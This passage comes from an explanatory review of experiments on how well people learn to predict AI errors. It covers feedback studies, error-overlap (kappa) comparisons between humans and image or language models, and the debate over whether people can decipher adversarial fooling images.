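| Simple baseline | 58.3% (always predict "right") | 31.4% (always give Vicki's most common answer to that question) |
| People without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| People who had feedback on 50 pictures | 75.8% | 51.1% |

Participants could have achieved some of their seemingly large improvement in predicting failures without learning which pictures Vicki would get wrong. Suppose Vicki was right on 90% of the pictures for one question and 30% for another. Always predicting success would score 60% overall. If feedback taught people only that Vicki was good at the first question and bad at the second, they would predict success on the first and failure on the second, scoring 90% and 70%, or 80% on average. The 58.3% baseline combines all seven questions, so comparing scores with it can't rule out this explanation.

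People's predictions of Vicki's exact answers are better evidence of learning, because the baseline already accounts for Vicki's most common answer to each question and people with feedback beat it by almost 20 percentage points. They learned, for example, that Vicki answers "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" rather than a clock time, and that it relies on the rough layout of the scene instead of counting people carefully. People wouldn't guess these patterns by asking what they themselves would say.

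These comparisons were small, though. No more than two people worked on each question in each condition, so each average comes from at most 14 people.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tested whether showing people some of Vicki's inner workings helped. One display was a bar chart of Vicki's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers themselves. Two others highlighted the parts of the picture that most influenced the answer, and one of these also highlighted the most influential words in the question. None of the displays significantly improved predictions, whether or not people also had feedback. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the displays that weren't there.

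The confidence bars may have contained too little information. A small neural network trained to predict Vicki's failures from Vicki's top five confidence scores was right only 61.4% of the time. A similar network that used the scores for all 1,000 answers reached 81%. People who had only practice and feedback did much better than the network with five scores, which may explain why the bars added little to what people had learned.

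### Simple error boundaries and random errors

People predicting Vicki's behaviour could use both feedback and their own view of the picture. Bansal and colleagues removed the second source in the game whose payoffs appeared earlier. Players inspected objects on an assembly line with advice from a simulated AI called Marvin. The researchers randomly generated the rule for which objects were defective, and players weren't meant to learn it. To score well, players had to learn when Marvin was wrong and press a button in those cases to get the right answer.

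On average, players came closer to the best possible score as the game went on, but their learning could be uneven. One player had to learn that Marvin was wrong about every small circle. She first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, but kept losing money on small blue ones. She eventually learned to override Marvin on the blue ones too, then made another mistake on a red one before she started treating all small circles the same way. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds.

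Players earned more when the error boundary was simple. They did better when Marvin failed on objects that fitted one description, such as "red and square", than when it failed on objects that fitted either of two, such as "red and square" or "small and circular". Scores generally fell when objects had more visible features, since players had more possible rules to consider. But when Marvin's errors fitted a single description, adding a condition to it raised scores, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors becoming more specific.

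They also varied how reliably the rule predicted Marvin's errors. In the simplest version, Marvin was wrong about every object that fitted the description and right about all the others. In two other versions, it was wrong about 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted and right about all the rest. In all three, the share of players who made the best choice rose over time and approached 100%. In the last version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that didn't, and the share of players who made the best choice stayed close to 50%.

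This suggests that a few errors in unexpected places can make a pattern much harder to learn. However, the payoffs may account for some of the difference. When Marvin was never wrong about objects outside the description, accepting its advice on one always earned 4 cents. When it was wrong about them 15% of the time, accepting earned an average of only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent. With so little to gain, some players may have been cautious about accepting even though they knew the rule.

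The results probably also overstate how well a typical player learns. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 people for each condition and removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude those who weren't really trying. This would also have excluded people who tried and failed to learn.

### When people keep expecting an AI to be good at everything

Players in Bansal and colleagues' game had no reason to expect Marvin to fail on one kind of object rather than another. People usually start with some expectations about an AI, and feedback has to overcome them.

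Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, studied this with trivia questions. Their 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either an AI or another person. Two thirds then saw the actual scores. The researchers matched the AI's accuracy on each topic to that of the other people, so participants had no good reason to end up with different estimates for the AI and for a person.

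Without feedback, participants expected the AI to score 3.0 points (out of 12) higher than themselves, but other people to score only 0.8 points higher. With feedback, they adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Even after 16 sets, they rated the more accurate AI about 0.6 points higher than the equally accurate person.

To find out what participants believed about the AI's strengths and weaknesses, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method that researchers developed for analysing test results. It assumes that a score *x* depends on the test-taker's ability *a* and the difficulty of the questions *d*:

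*x* = *f*(*a* − *d*)

The function *f* turns the difference into a score, with some random variation. Researchers can't observe ability or difficulty directly, but they can estimate both from many scores. If most people do badly on a set of questions, it is probably difficult, and someone who does well on it probably has high ability. Kelly and colleagues applied the same equation to the scores that participants expected the AI to get. This gave estimates of how able participants thought the AI was and how difficult they thought each set would be for it.

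They then compared a version in which the AI had one general ability with another in which it had a separate ability for each topic. If a participant expects the AI to get 11 out of 12 right on cities and 5 out of 12 on mathematics, and the two sets are equally difficult, only separate abilities can explain both estimates. The version with separate abilities predicted later estimates somewhat better, so participants had learned at least something about the AI's strengths and weaknesses.

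People thought abilities in different topics were much more closely related in an AI than in a person. At the start, people assigned to a less accurate AI overestimated it on some topics and underestimated it on mathematics and video games. After seeing its first results, they lowered their estimates on all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their estimates were already too low. By the end, their estimates for different topics were still too close together.

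People can reasonably start by assuming that one AI is about equally good at different topics. In this experiment, the researchers chose a language model separately for each topic to match human scores, so what participants saw as one AI could be several. But participants had four sets of results on each topic and didn't make full use of them.

Kelly and colleagues also tested for difficulty projection, using a version of their model in which participants thought the other person or AI had a different ability from their own but found the same questions difficult. This version best explained what participants expected of other people. For the AI, a version with no link to participants' own ability or difficulties fitted slightly better. People therefore seem to have relied less on their own experience of the questions when judging the AI than when judging other people. This result applies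 to total scores on sets of 12 questions, and people might still project difficulty when predicting the answer to a single question.

### Not noticing which errors an assistant makes

Participants may also miss a simple pattern when they have to do the task themselves. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, ran an experiment with 58 users of Stall Catchers, an online game that helps research on Alzheimer's disease. Volunteers watch short videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or has stalled.

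The researchers added a simulated assistant that was right 75% of the time. For one group of users, it made equal numbers of errors on flowing and stalled vessels. For a second group, nine out of ten errors were on stalled vessels, and for a third, nine out of ten were on flowing ones. Users saw 40 videos with the assistant's advice and learned the correct answer after each one. They then saw 40 more without feedback.

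Afterwards, 72% of users disagreed or were unsure when asked if they knew what types of errors the assistant was making. When they had to say which kind of vessel it made more errors on, most said it made equal numbers on both. Twelve of the 19 people whose assistant did make equal numbers gave that answer, as did 21 of the 33 whose assistant made nearly all its errors on one kind. Only nine of those 33 identified the right kind. People answered "equal" about as often whether or not it was true, so it was probably a default answer for those who hadn't noticed a pattern.

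Users could still reject bad advice without knowing the pattern. The most skilled users rejected about 80% of the assistant's wrong recommendations and 9% of its right ones, while the least skilled rejected 36% of the wrong ones and 23% of the right ones (calculated from the percentages that Inkpen and colleagues report). These differences suggest that users judged the advice mainly by looking at the video, and that skill at spotting stalled vessels helped them more than anything they had learned about the assistant.

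That is somewhat reassuring for people who are good at the task, but it doesn't help those who need the assistant most. If a user can't tell whether the blood is flowing, she has to rely on what she knows about the assistant. Nineteen users mentioned consulting or following its advice when they were unsure. It would have helped them to know that its "flowing" recommendations were much less reliable than its "stalled" ones, or the reverse.

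### Feeling able to predict a system

People may not realise that they haven't learned a system's pattern of errors. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a questionnaire that measures how well people feel they can predict a system. Respondents rate six statements from 1 to 7, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give."

They used it in an experiment with 200 people and a simple program that classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The program adds up scores for individual words, which leads to some predictable errors, such as classifying "Wasn't good..." as positive. Participants saw how it classified 20 reviews, half of them incorrectly, and then predicted how it would classify new ones.

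How well people felt they could predict the program had almost no correlation with how well they did (*r* = 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). But in a more flexible analysis, which allowed for curved relationships and accounted for trust and other factors, people who felt more able to predict the program did moderately better, and people who trusted it more did worse. The feeling may carry a little information, but it isn't a reliable way to judge whether someone has practised enough.

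For some participants, Schuff and colleagues added random noise to the word scores, which made the program less consistent. These participants predicted its verdicts less accurately than the others but felt just as able to predict them. The program presented its reasons either by highlighting the important words in colour or by showing the same information in a bar chart. People who saw the highlighting felt more able to predict the program, but their predictions were no better.

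In a separate experiment, 200 people saw an invented program that sorted coloured shapes into categories A and B. This time, their ratings varied with how predictable the program was. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people's own opinions about whether a review is positive give them a false sense of understanding the program, and that people have to consider what they have seen the program do when they have no opinion of their own, such as on whether a red circle is an A.

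If this is right, it helps explain how belief projection can make people overconfident. But the two experiments also differed in other ways, and the researchers have not tested this explanation directly.

### When practice helps

More practice does not guarantee more learning. People got much better at predicting Vicki after fifty pictures with feedback, while the 137 trials in Bos and colleagues' experiment raised accuracy by only four percentage points. People predicting Vicki saw the same question every time, which probably helped them spot what its answers had in common.

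Practice teaches people an AI's pattern of errors only if they find out whether its answers were right, and in ordinary use they often don't. Someone who asks a chatbot for facts and never checks them sees what it says but doesn't learn when it is wrong.

Researchers have rarely studied this kind of learning. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI. Only ten gave participants feedback on the correct answers in at least one condition, and only three of those tracked how participants' use of the AI changed over time. In studies with feedback, people and AI together did slightly better on average than whichever performed best alone, while in studies without it they did slightly worse. Neither gap was clearly different from zero. No study tested the effect of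 feedback by giving it to only some participants, so other differences between the studies could explain the results.

Two studies from 2026 track people's beliefs about an AI more closely. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* describes an experiment with questions about grammar, travel and pictures, in which participants saw the correct answer, their own answer and the AI's after every trial. If participants hadn't seen the correct answer, a change in their belief about the AI could have reflected doubt about the question or their own ability. In *The Belief Update Gate*, participants also got feedback on each trial, then estimated how likely the AI was to be correct in future. Such estimates can become more accurate without helping people predict particular errors.

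People can predict particular errors only if some visible sign distinguishes them from correct answers. Using detailed data from three studies, Berger, Burton and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI only when informative signals were available. The sign may also be easier to learn if it fits what people already expect. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) proposes, as an idea for future research, that people need fewer examples to form a general picture of a tool when its behaviour matches their expectations. If so, projection and learning can work together. A person who expects a classifier to make errors on blurred pictures might need only a few examples to confirm it, but many more to discover that it also makes errors on sharp pictures of upside-down chairs.

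Practice should also resemble the situation in which people will use what they learn. In one version of the Vicki experiment, participants practised on groups of 4 to 16 pictures to which Vicki had given the same answer. This made the patterns easier to see, and they guessed 68.7% of the answers correctly during practice. But they later predicted only 41.6% of the answers for single pictures correctly, compared with 51.1% for people who had practised on single pictures.

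Outside experiments, people choose which tasks to give an AI, and this limits what they can learn. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) models this mathematically. If a user thinks an AI is unreliable at some task, she avoids using it for that task and never gets evidence that could change her mind, even if the AI improves. In the model, she can discover an improvement by trying tasks she considers borderline, because success there is also evidence about similar tasks. Improvements in tasks very different from the ones she uses it for do not affect her beliefs.

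An update can make some of what a user has learned about an AI's errors out of date. Bansal and colleagues describe their earlier work, which showed that replacing an AI with a more accurate one could make people and AI perform worse together, because the new version made errors where users had learned to trust the old one. They recommend that developers try to avoid introducing such errors. Chandrasekaran and colleagues were more hopeful because they found, in informal tests, that people's ability to predict one question-answering program carried over to another. They still suggested that people practice with the system after every major update.

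## Whether machines fail where people struggle

Difficulty projection, which Dreyfuss and Raux studied with mathematics problems, can work only if the machine makes more errors on the tasks that people find hard. The machine did so in the earlier example of 100 images, where a person who predicted failure on the 20 hard images correctly predicted 8 of the 12 errors.

Suppose instead that the machine gets 12% of the hard images wrong and 12% of the easy ones. It still makes 12 errors, but on average only 2.4 of them are on hard images. The same person now catches about 2 of the 12 errors and raises about 18 false alarms, which is no better than choosing 20 images at random. With the payoffs from Bansal and colleagues' game, she would earn 128 cents by overriding the machine on the hard images, but 160 cents by accepting every answer.

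### Measuring error overlap

Accuracy alone can't show whether machines fail where people struggle. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) notes that two systems with the same accuracy can fail on different items. It also notes that two accurate systems will agree on most items by chance, because both are usually right.

Suppose a person and a machine each label 90 of 100 images correctly. If their errors are unrelated, the machine has a 10% chance of failing on each of the 10 images the person gets wrong, so on average they share one error. If they share five, something is probably making the same images hard for both.

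Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy: quantifying trial-by-trial behaviour of CNNs and humans by measuring error consistency*, turned this comparison into a score. They count the share of items on which two agents are either both right or both wrong, *c*(obs). For agents with accuracies *p* and *q* whose errors are unrelated, the expected share is

*c*(exp) = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

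With two accuracies of 90%, this gives 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The score, a statistic called Cohen's kappa (κ), is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most there could be:

κ = (*c*(obs) − *c*(exp)) / (1 − *c*(exp))

A score of 0 means that the two agents' errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same items.

| Errors shared (of 10 each) | Both right or both wrong | κ |
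|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 0 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 100% | 1 |

The middle column is also the score a person would get by predicting that the machine fails exactly where she does. With five shared errors, she would predict half of the machine's errors, but her 90% score would only match the baseline of always predicting that the machine is correct. So even a fairly high κ doesn't guarantee that her predictions beat that baseline.

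κ is not entirely separate from accuracy either. If the person gets 80 images right and the machine 90, they can share at most 10 errors, and κ can't go above 0.62. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) treats this dependence as a problem, and is mainly concerned with how uncertain such scores are. When both agents are very accurate, a handful of images can decide the result.

### Older image classifiers

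Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks, the dominant type of image classifier at the time. The people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from 16 categories, such as "car" or "dog". Ten people took each of three tests with altered pictures: line drawings, black silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface texture of another.

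On the pictures with swapped textures, error overlap (κ) averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, also scored 0.07 with people, but 0.71 with ResNet-50. AlexNet, from 2012, scored 0.08 with people. The networks therefore tended to fail on the same pictures as each other, and these had little relation to the pictures people got wrong.

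Error overlap between networks and people was also close to zero on the line drawings. On silhouettes, however, it was higher for the more accurate networks. It was lower for the more accurate networks on ordinary photographs, but only two people took that test, and people and networks were both right about 96% of the time, which left few errors to compare.

The 0.07 figure can't be assumed to hold for everyday pictures, because it comes from images that separate shape and texture, two cues that normally go together. One example is a cat with the skin of an elephant. *LAION-C* (2025) tested newer models on distorted images and found κ scores of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people. These scores are above chance, but the paper concludes that the differences are "still quite large".

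One reason for the low overlap may be that people and networks use different parts of a picture. In *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2019) asked people to choose the segments of an image that mattered most for recognising the object, and compared their choices with the segments that most influenced three networks. In a picture of women wearing kimonos, people chose the kimonos, while the networks also relied on the women's faces and hands. A kimono on a hanger would seem just as easy to a person, but a network that depended on faces and hands would lose some of its evidence.

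### When the machine is more accurate than people

A machine that outperforms people will often succeed where they fail, so difficulty projection may be less useful for predicting its errors. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, studied this situation using a version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as "frog" and "truck", in which crowd workers had given each picture three labels. They trained 13 classifiers on the workers' labels for 40,000 pictures and tested them on another 10,000. The workers' labels were right 82–83% of the time, while the classifiers were right 84.5% to 90.0% of the time.

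The classifiers tended to make the same mistakes as each other but different mistakes from the workers. This remained true when the researchers trained them on different sets of labels or used different types of network.

In one case, the overlap can be calculated from the published figures. A classifier with 85.0% accuracy and a set of workers' labels with 81.9% accuracy were both wrong on 4.2% of the pictures, compared with 2.7% expected by chance (κ ≈ 0.10). The same classifier and the most accurate one were both wrong on 7.7%, compared with 1.5% expected by chance (κ ≈ 0.56). Predicting that the first classifier would fail wherever the worker's label was wrong would have caught 28% of its errors and wrongly flagged 16% of its correct answers.

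Liu and colleagues then sorted the pictures by how hard they were for machines, using a classifier's own confidence in one analysis and the share of other classifiers that got the picture right in another. Machine accuracy rose steeply as the pictures got easier (a slope of 1.00), while the workers' accuracy hardly changed (slopes of 0.11 and 0.08). They also sorted the pictures by how hard they were for people, using how long people took to label each picture and how much they disagreed in a separate set of labels, with at least 47 per picture. People and machines both did much worse on the pictures that were harder for people.

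For anyone trying to predict a machine's errors, the sorting by human difficulty is the relevant one, and it supports projection. It is odd, though, that human difficulty predicts machine errors so well when machine difficulty predicts human errors so poorly. Liu and colleagues reply that the two measures group the pictures differently. Carelessness may also explain it, since a worker who labels thousands of tiny pictures will sometimes click the wrong button regardless of the picture. Such slips would weaken any link between a single worker's errors and a machine's, but they would mostly cancel out across 47 people. If that is right, a person will predict a classifier's errors better by asking whether people in general would hesitate over a picture than by asking whether she would get it wrong.

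Although the classifiers were more accurate overall, people were more often right on pictures where the classifiers had low confidence. Using a worker's label for those pictures raised the first classifier's accuracy from 85.0% to 90.1%. Nobody had to predict the classifier's errors, because its confidence scores showed which pictures to give to a worker. Liu and colleagues caution that their findings come from one dataset and may not apply to others.

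### Vision-language models

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 vision models, including chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 80 of the silhouettes that people had labelled for the earlier research. They compared each model's answers with the share of the ten participants who got each silhouette right, so their κ measures how closely the model's errors follow how difficult the silhouettes were for people.

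The participants were right 71.9% of the time, and the overlap between two participants' errors (κ) averaged 0.489. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the participants, but only four of those had errors that overlapped with the participants' as much as the participants' did with each other's: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-Pro and GPT-5.5. The other 30 typically reached about 78% of that overlap. A model's accuracy only weakly predicted how human-like its errors were (a rank correlation of 0.38).

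The table shows five of the chatbots. The last three columns, calculated from the published accuracies and κ scores, show how well someone would do on average by predicting that the model fails wherever one of the ten participants failed.

| Model | Accuracy | κ with people | Errors foreseen | Correct answers wrongly predicted to fail | Predictions that come true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 | 78% | 14% | 84% |
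| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 | 69% | 15% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.3% | 0.436 | 72% | 19% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 | 62% | 19% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 | 61% | 21% | 76% |

Human failures would help predict errors for all five models, but the predictions beat a baseline that assumes the model is always correct only for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. For Claude Sonnet 5, they score more than six points below that baseline.

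Scores also varied between versions of Claude Opus. Version 4.5 scored 0.431, 4.6 scored 0.589, 4.7 scored 0.329 and 4.8 scored 0.389. Some of this variation is probably noise, since there were only 80 silhouettes. If the drop after 4.6 is real, human difficulty was a less reliable guide to where the later versions failed.

These results are much more favourable to difficulty projection than the swapped-texture results, but they come from a single unusual task. Participants saw each silhouette for only a fifth of a second, and a user who can look for as long as they like will find fewer of them hard. Athreya and Malladi also tested how models group colours and objects, and the ranking of the models changed considerably from task to task, so a model with human-like errors on silhouettes may not resemble people on other tasks.

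### Language models

The most detailed comparison for language models is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), though the models it covers are now old. The study tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and small editing jobs such as extracting the domain from an email address.

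For most tasks, the researchers looked for a feature that tracked how hard people expected a question to be, such as the number of digits to carry in a sum or letters in an anagram. They converted this feature to a scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, and a 16-letter anagram scored 97. Because the scale measures expected difficulty rather than the share of people who actually got the question wrong, it is close to what an ordinary user would rely on.

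All the models gave fewer correct answers as the questions got harder for people, and the correlations were high except for the BLOOM models on addition. This suggests that users would have been right to doubt the answers to hard questions more than the answers to easy ones.

A user would have been wrong to trust the models' answers to easy questions. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right, and the GPT models also failed on some very simple ones. The only exception was GPT-4, which answered easy science questions almost perfectly. Zhou and colleagues describe a user whose model can add 50-digit numbers but fails when she types "Add 3913 and 92".

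GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. This kind of improvement makes difficulty projection less useful. In the 100-image example, suppose the machine's errors on hard images fall from 8 to 4 while its errors on easy images stay at 4. A person who predicts failure on the hard images would then catch half of the machine's errors instead of two thirds, and raise 16 false alarms instead of 12.

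The later models also declined to answer less often. Early models often avoided a question or gave a reply that was clearly not an answer, so users could tell they had failed. Later models more often gave a wrong answer that sounded sensible. In a separate test, people who checked the models' answers often missed errors, including on difficult questions.

Zhou and colleagues also collected dozens of examples from models released after their main tests, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which a model still failed on something easy or answered a question beyond its ability. They call these examples anecdotal. They prove that such errors still happened but don't show how common they were, because someone looking for failures will find them in almost any system.

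These figures may not hold for the language models of 2026. Human difficulty could now be a better guide to model errors than it was for GPT-4 if developers have since removed most errors on easy questions, or a worse one if they have made faster progress on hard questions than on easy ones.

### How much another network can predict

Errors that don't fall on the images people find hard might still follow some other pattern in the images. In *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, Han and Zhang (2025) looked for one by training a neural network, the "mentor", to predict from a picture whether another network, the "mentee", would label it correctly. The mentees were a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, a newer type of network, and their accuracy ranged from 76% to 97% on three collections of photographs.

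The researchers used 70% of the pictures to train the mentors and the rest to test them. During training, the mentors learned from the mentee's right and wrong answers and from the probability it gave each label. During testing, they received only the picture. Some pictures were ordinary photographs, some had added noise, blur or other distortions, and some were adversarial images, which the researchers altered slightly to make the mentee fail.

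Mentors could predict all three kinds of error to some extent, and those trained on adversarial images did best, even on ordinary and distorted pictures. This may be partly because errors on ordinary pictures are scarce. The ResNet-50 mentee was right on 97% of the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10, so a mentor trained on 70% of those pictures would have only about 210 errors to learn from.

At least some of a classifier's errors must therefore depend on something in the picture itself, and a better mentor might find more. This doesn't show that a person could detect the same things. Han and Zhang found that a mentor trained on one mentee could also predict the errors of another, which fits the evidence that networks tend to fail on the same pictures. Each mentor was a network that had already learned to label ImageNet photographs. Its predictions may have been a version of difficulty projection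 that worked well because the same pictures were hard for both networks. People making the same kind of guess rely on a very different visual system.

### Where the link holds

What people find hard has been a better guide to where machines fail than what people find easy has been to where machines succeed. Machines did worse on the items people found hard in CIFAR-10 photographs, in silhouettes, and, for models up to GPT-4, in nearly all of the language tasks. In Cino and colleagues' study, dermatologists also did much worse on the skin images that every network had misclassified.

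The link between human difficulty and machine errors is weak or absent when an alteration affects machines and people differently. Human and machine errors barely overlapped for images with swapped textures or for line drawings. People recognised nearly all of Mueller and colleagues' altered tools, so human difficulty could hardly have predicted machine errors on them.

The most common uses are among the least studied. Athreya and Malladi measured error overlap for recent chatbots only on silhouettes, so their results don't show how much errors overlap on ordinary photographs, documents or screenshots. Most of the image studies also measured difficulty by people's actual errors or disagreements, which a user would have to guess.

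## Whether people can foresee errors no person would make

Some image classifier errors look absurd to people. Changing a small patch of pixels in a photograph of a daisy can make a network label it "jaguar", although people still see a daisy. The altered photograph is an adversarial image, one made or selected so that a classifier mislabels it.

Errors on adversarial images are hard to predict from one's own perception. A person who sees an adversarial image of a daisy will expect the network to answer "daisy", whether she assumes that it shares her belief about the image or that it finds the daisy as easy to recognise as she does.

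In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, the psychologists Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone distinguish two kinds of adversarial image. One kind, fooling images, are patterns that don't depict anything but that a network confidently labels as a familiar object. Some have regular shapes, such as the rows of red lines that a network labelled "baseball". Others look like coloured television static, including one labelled "armadillo".

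Perturbed images are ordinary pictures that a network would normally get right, altered so that it gets them wrong. Sometimes the change is visible, as when a patch of noise in the corner of a photograph makes a network call a subway train a "milk can". Other changes are too small for a person to notice. In a well-known example, tiny changes to every pixel turn a network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon".

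### Guessing the machine's answer

Nguyen and colleagues, who created the fooling images in 2015, described some of them as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Zhou and Firestone tested this claim. They recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments and kept the data from 1,595, after removing those who didn't finish or who answered too quickly.

The researchers told participants about a machine that names what is in a picture but sometimes "gives surprising answers". They said that the pictures in the experiment had led to such answers, and asked participants to guess the machine's answers.

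In the first experiment, participants saw 48 patterned fooling images, each with two labels. One was the label that AlexNet, the 2012 network, had given the image, and the other was a label it had given a random different image in the set. For a round golden blob, the options might be "bagel" and "pinwheel". Participants chose the label AlexNet had given the image 74% of the time. The second experiment replaced the random label with AlexNet's second-ranked label for the same image, which for the golden blob was "pretzel". In the third, participants chose from all 48 labels.

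The other experiments used different images, including altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with a misleading surface texture. Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants agreed with the network more often than chance. The average agreement in the table comes from *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020), which reanalysed the published data.

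| Images | Task | Participants counted as above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 patterns | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Same 48 | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Same 48 | Guess the network's label from all 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Same 48 | "What is this?", with all 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| 8 static images | Find the image that matches a label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
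| 100 altered digits | Choose from the nine other digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| 22 photographs with a noisy patch | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| 106 textured 3D objects | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 60% | 50% |

Zhou and Firestone concluded that people's intuitions can help them predict a machine's labels, even for pictures made to fool it. They also inferred that people and networks give weight to some of the same features, or at least can. They did not claim this for every adversarial image, and doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda photo that a network labels "gibbon".

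In the "What is this?" experiment, participants didn't have to think about a machine, only pick the label they thought fitted the image best. They matched AlexNet about as often as those who were trying to guess its answer, so trying to "think like a machine" seems to have added little to people's own view of the image. Belief projection did somewhat better than one might expect with patterns that depict nothing, because people who have to pick a label sometimes pick the same one as the network.

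Participants also improved during the experiment with static images, which Zhou and Firestone took as a sign that people might learn to decipher such images with practice. But all eight images stayed on the screen throughout, so some of the improvement could have come from ruling out images that participants had already matched to a label.

### How much agreement there was

The table's third column gives percentages of participants, which can be high even if each person agreed with AlexNet on only a few images. Participants chose from 48 labels for each of 48 images, so random guessing would match AlexNet on one image on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched it on two or more images, plus half of those who matched it on exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that, by this measure, about 45% of participants would count as agreeing with the network even if they were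 blindfolded.

The actual figures of 88% and 90% are far above 45%, so the agreement was not due to chance alone. But it was small. Participants matched AlexNet on about five of the 48 images, and none of the 335 people in the two experiments matched it on as many as half.

Agreement in the first experiment was more robust, but a stricter count lowers it too. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), a blog post that also used the published data, counted only participants whose scores were too high to be explained by chance. This reduced the share of participants with above-chance agreement from 98% to 81%, and the same test reduced the share of images with above-chance agreement from 94% to 85%.

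Much of the agreement on the 48-label task came from particular images. One that AlexNet called "chainlink fence" looks like a chain-link fence, and one it called "computer keyboard" contains rows of rectangles. Dujmović and colleagues found agreement at or below chance on 21 of the 48 images. On average, AlexNet's label was the ninth or tenth most popular choice among participants. The researchers suggest that people made educated guesses from simple features such as colour or curvature, which can rule out many labels but rarely identify a single one.

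### Changing the answer options and the images

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments. In the first, they took ten of the 48 patterns and offered four labels for each. When the three wrong options were random, participants chose the network's label 49.8% of the time, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. For a second group, the researchers picked wrong options that shared some visible feature with the image. For example, the options for a glowing orange curve that the network called "volcano" included "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". This group chose the network's label only 28.5% of the time. All of these alternatives had also been available to the network, which gave its own labels with more than 99% confidence.

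People's agreement with the network also depended heavily on which images they saw. Nguyen and colleagues had produced five fooling images for each category, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the category. New participants then saw either the ten best images or the ten worst, with wrong options chosen at random. Agreement was well above chance for the best images and below chance for the worst, although the network was equally confident about both sets.

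In the third experiment, participants chose from ten labels for each image. They chose the same label as the network for about 26% of the images designed to fool classifiers of ordinary photographs. For images designed to fool classifiers of handwritten digits, their agreement with the network was close to the 10% expected from guessing.

For the fourth, the researchers generated new static-like images and showed participants three at a time, along with photographs of the object that a network had "recognised" in one of the three. Participants did no better than chance at picking that image, either overall or on any single image.

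The last experiment used 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. If these networks had been responding to something people could also see, people should have done well. They beat chance when the wrong options were random, but scored slightly below chance when the options shared features with the image.

This result bears on Zhou and Firestone's "knowable noise" conjecture, which applies to systems that recognise ordinary images about as accurately as people do. If an alteration is visible and still fools such systems when the image is rotated or shown to another network, they expected people to judge that the image resembles the label the machine gives it. The 20 images resembled their labels more than they resembled random labels, but no more than they resembled several other labels that the networks had rejected.

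### Firestone's reply

Firestone was one of the critique's reviewers for *eLife*, which published the exchange. The comments defending the 2019 study are evidently his. He argued that the study had the modest aim of showing that the images were not "totally unrecognizable". If 95% of the people on a diet lose some weight, he wrote, nobody can call the diet totally ineffective, even if most of them lose very little. He accepted that overall agreement might be low, but pointed out that the critics' own averages were above chance in every original experiment.

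Dujmović and colleagues replied that the 2019 study had also described "surprisingly universal agreement" and said that people could appreciate deeper features of the images. They added that Nguyen and colleagues had claimed only that unrecognisable images were possible, and had noted that some fooling images make sense once a viewer knows the label.

Firestone also objected that the critics had picked rival labels that looked right to them, so it was no surprise that other people found them tempting. He noted that the 2019 study had already found less agreement when the alternative was AlexNet's second choice. These are fair points, and they mean that 28.5% is not a typical score. But random options are not typical either, because the network chose from 1,000 labels that included the tempting rivals. Anyone predicting its answer without a short list would have to reject those rivals too.

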